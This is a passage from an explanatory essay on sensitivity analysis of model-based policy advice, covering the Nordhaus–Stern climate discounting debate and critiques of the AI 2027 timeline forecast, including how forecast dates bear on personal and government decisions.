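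The economist John Quiggin, in a 2006 blog post called *Sensitivity Analysis*, agreed that time preference was the crucial parameter. It is an unusual input because no measurement of the climate can settle how much a future person's welfare should count. The Stern Review held that only the possibility of human extinction justifies counting it for less. Mityakov and Rühl (2009) objected that a time preference rate near zero discriminates against people alive now. The sensitivity test showed that a recommendation presented as economics depended heavily on an ethical commitment, though it did not show who was right.

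Nordhaus then ran the model a third time, which made the picture more complicated. In the standard growth model that both sides used, with a constant population,

r = ρ + αg

where r is the return on capital, g is the growth of consumption per person, and α is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. The Stern Review set α to 1. If consumption grows by 2% a year, its values imply a return of 0.1 + 1 × 2 = 2.1%, well below the 5% or so that Nordhaus took from markets. He kept ρ at 0.1% but raised α to 2.25 to match observed returns and savings, and the recommended price fell to $19.55.

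This third run gives future generations almost the same weight as the present one but produces nearly the same carbon price as DICE did originally. This is because future people are much richer in the model, so a dollar is worth less to them. The effect of ρ therefore depends on α, and varying ρ alone exaggerates the effect of treating generations impartially. α also expresses an ethical view about how much more a dollar should count for the poor than for the rich. Requiring both values to fit market returns assumes that what people earn and save today shows how they ought to treat their descendants, and someone who rejects that assumption has no reason to accept the $19.55.

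Nordhaus concluded that the case for extreme immediate action would not survive ordinary discounting, which was true in DICE as he had built it. Dietz and Stern (2014) kept a high rate of time preference but let climate change affect economic growth itself, made damages rise more steeply with warming, and included the risk of severe warming. With these changes, strong emissions controls were optimal in DICE too. Sterner and Persson (2008), in *An Even Sterner Review*, had already changed DICE so that the relative prices of goods not sold in markets rose as those goods became scarcer compared with manufactured goods, which raises the value of future climate damage. Nordhaus's three runs could not have shown that the discount rate was decisive only within one model structure.

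### Auditing a model's purpose

Sensitivity auditing examines the whole path from a model to a policy recommendation. Saltelli (2016) says it grew out of uncertainty and sensitivity analysis and applies to model-based evidence used for policy. An auditor asks who built the model and why, looks for unstated assumptions, and checks whether the modellers exaggerated or played down the uncertainty. The auditor also asks whether the model's results answer the question policymakers face. Much of this cannot be expressed as a number, so an audit usually ends in a written judgement instead of an index.

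Nordhaus's paper compares the Stern Review's best-known claim, that climate change could cost the equivalent of 20% of consumption "now and forever", with the yearly figures for the severe scenario. Average losses in that scenario were below 1% of world output in 2050, 2.9% in 2100 and 13.8% in 2200. The Stern Review converted these into a constant annual loss. Because it hardly discounted the future, the centuries after 2200 dominated the average and brought it to 14.4%. Further adjustments raised it to 20%. The arithmetic may be sound on its own terms, but a reader who took "now" to mean the present day would have badly misunderstood the claim.

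The same questions apply to forecasts of AI. For *AI 2027*, for example, the people who wrote the scenario also chose the inputs of the model offered in support of it.

### Should anyone publish a model built on judgement?

titotal's objection to the *AI 2027* model went beyond its curve and its code. In physics, titotal wrote, a model needs a strong theoretical justification or a good match with existing data before anyone bases decisions on it, and this one had neither. titotal declined to offer an alternative forecast, because turning vague beliefs into dates for particular years would only cement overconfidence.

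Other critics argued that such a model returns what its authors already believed. A reader who doubts that AI will soon accelerate its own development will doubt the inputs that represent this, and so has no reason to accept the output. Sarma and colleagues report the same criticism of Cotra's forecast, that the calculation may do little to change the minds of people who start with different beliefs about its key inputs. Some critics also worried that pages of charts and code would persuade readers who could not check them.

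In their reply, the forecasters at the AI Futures Project accept that the model rests on guesses, but say the realistic alternative is to guess without a model. They think a model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. Publishing the model shows readers where the dates came from and lets other people correct mistakes. The model also produces near-term predictions that people can check before the milestone arrives. The forecasters compare modeling to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which are useful preparation even though nobody expects them to predict the course of a war.

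Kokotajlo gives an example of how explicit numbers help. He strongly disagreed with a forecast by Ted Sanders, a forecaster at OpenAI, and went through its details to find out why. Sanders's median for the computation needed to run a transformative AI system was eight to ten orders of magnitude above that of GPT-4. Kokotajlo said he thought this was far too high, and the two had a productive exchange. If Sanders had written only that transformative AI was unlikely soon, Kokotajlo could not have located the disagreement.

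One critic suggested that forecasters open the main text with the assumptions that most constrain the result, along with tests of what happens when those assumptions change. Lifland replied that a more rigorous version would have taken much longer and would probably have led to similar conclusions about whether 2027 was plausible. His reply is hard to accept in full, since later corrections almost halved the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, to 30%. But 30% still makes 2027 plausible, and the corrections happened because outsiders could examine the code.

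Another critic suggested reporting imprecise probabilities. If a forecaster cannot give a reason to prefer a doubling time of five months to one of four, the forecaster should keep both. The uplift formula then gives a wait of 17 to 21 months, and the forecaster reports the whole range. This avoids some of the false precision, but it also makes forecasters harder to compare or score, and anyone who has to make a decision will still need to weigh the two ends of the range.

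The case for publishing a model is stronger for its inputs than for its structure. Anyone who opens the model can see a guess about the doubling time and replace it. The omission of diminishing returns was not written down as a guess, so to notice it a reader had to study the equations and know what to look for. Authors can reduce this problem by describing the model's form in plain words and saying which causes they left out, as the AI Futures Project did more fully in December 2025 than in April.

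### Which decisions depend on the date

Lifland points out that people cannot avoid acting on some view about when AI will arrive. His example is law school, which costs a lot at the start and pays off over a whole career. Someone who ignores AI when deciding whether to go is in effect assuming that it will arrive late. He argues that advice to prepare for extreme uncertainty does not help much, because a person who spreads the probability evenly over the next thousand years will act very differently from one who takes AI executives' short timelines somewhat seriously.

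A break-even probability shows whether a decision depends on the forecast. If a choice gains G when AI arrives late and loses L when it arrives early, it is worth making as long as the probability of early arrival is below

p* = G / (G + L)

Suppose a student starts a three-year programming degree in August 2026 and would regret it if Automated Coder arrived before graduation. If the gain would be twice the loss, p* is 67%. Interpolating between the percentiles published that month gives a chance of arrival by August 2029 of about 79% on Kokotajlo's forecast and about 44% on Lifland's, so the student should enrol under Lifland's forecast but not under Kokotajlo's. If the gain were nine times the loss, p* would be 90% and the student should enrol under either. Both forecasts assume the fastest feasible development, so any chance of a deliberate slowdown makes the degree more attractive.

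Sarma and colleagues sort public policies in a similar way. They consider some investments worthwhile whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, or through a completely different technology. These include technical expertise within government, the capacity to evaluate AI systems, ways to track trends in capability, and forums for international coordination. Strict near-term safety requirements, however, make sense only if AI arrives soon, and waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it does not. Even the investments that are worthwhile in every case use money that could go to present problems.

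For policies that depend on the date, they recommend deciding in advance which observations would prompt a reassessment. Their examples are AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks on their own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Security measures should respond to what AI systems have been shown to do, even before companies release them, while help for workers can respond to measured changes in employment and wages.

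Sarma and colleagues also say that whether arrival comes in 2027 or 2030 matters little operationally. This seems right for a policy that is already in place or quick to introduce, but not for one that takes three years to build. They acknowledge elsewhere that retraining programmes, portable benefits and better unemployment insurance need years of legislative and administrative work. A government that began in late 2026 could have them ready for arrival in 2030 but not in 2027. The forecast therefore affects when work has to start, even on a policy that would be useful whatever the arrival date.
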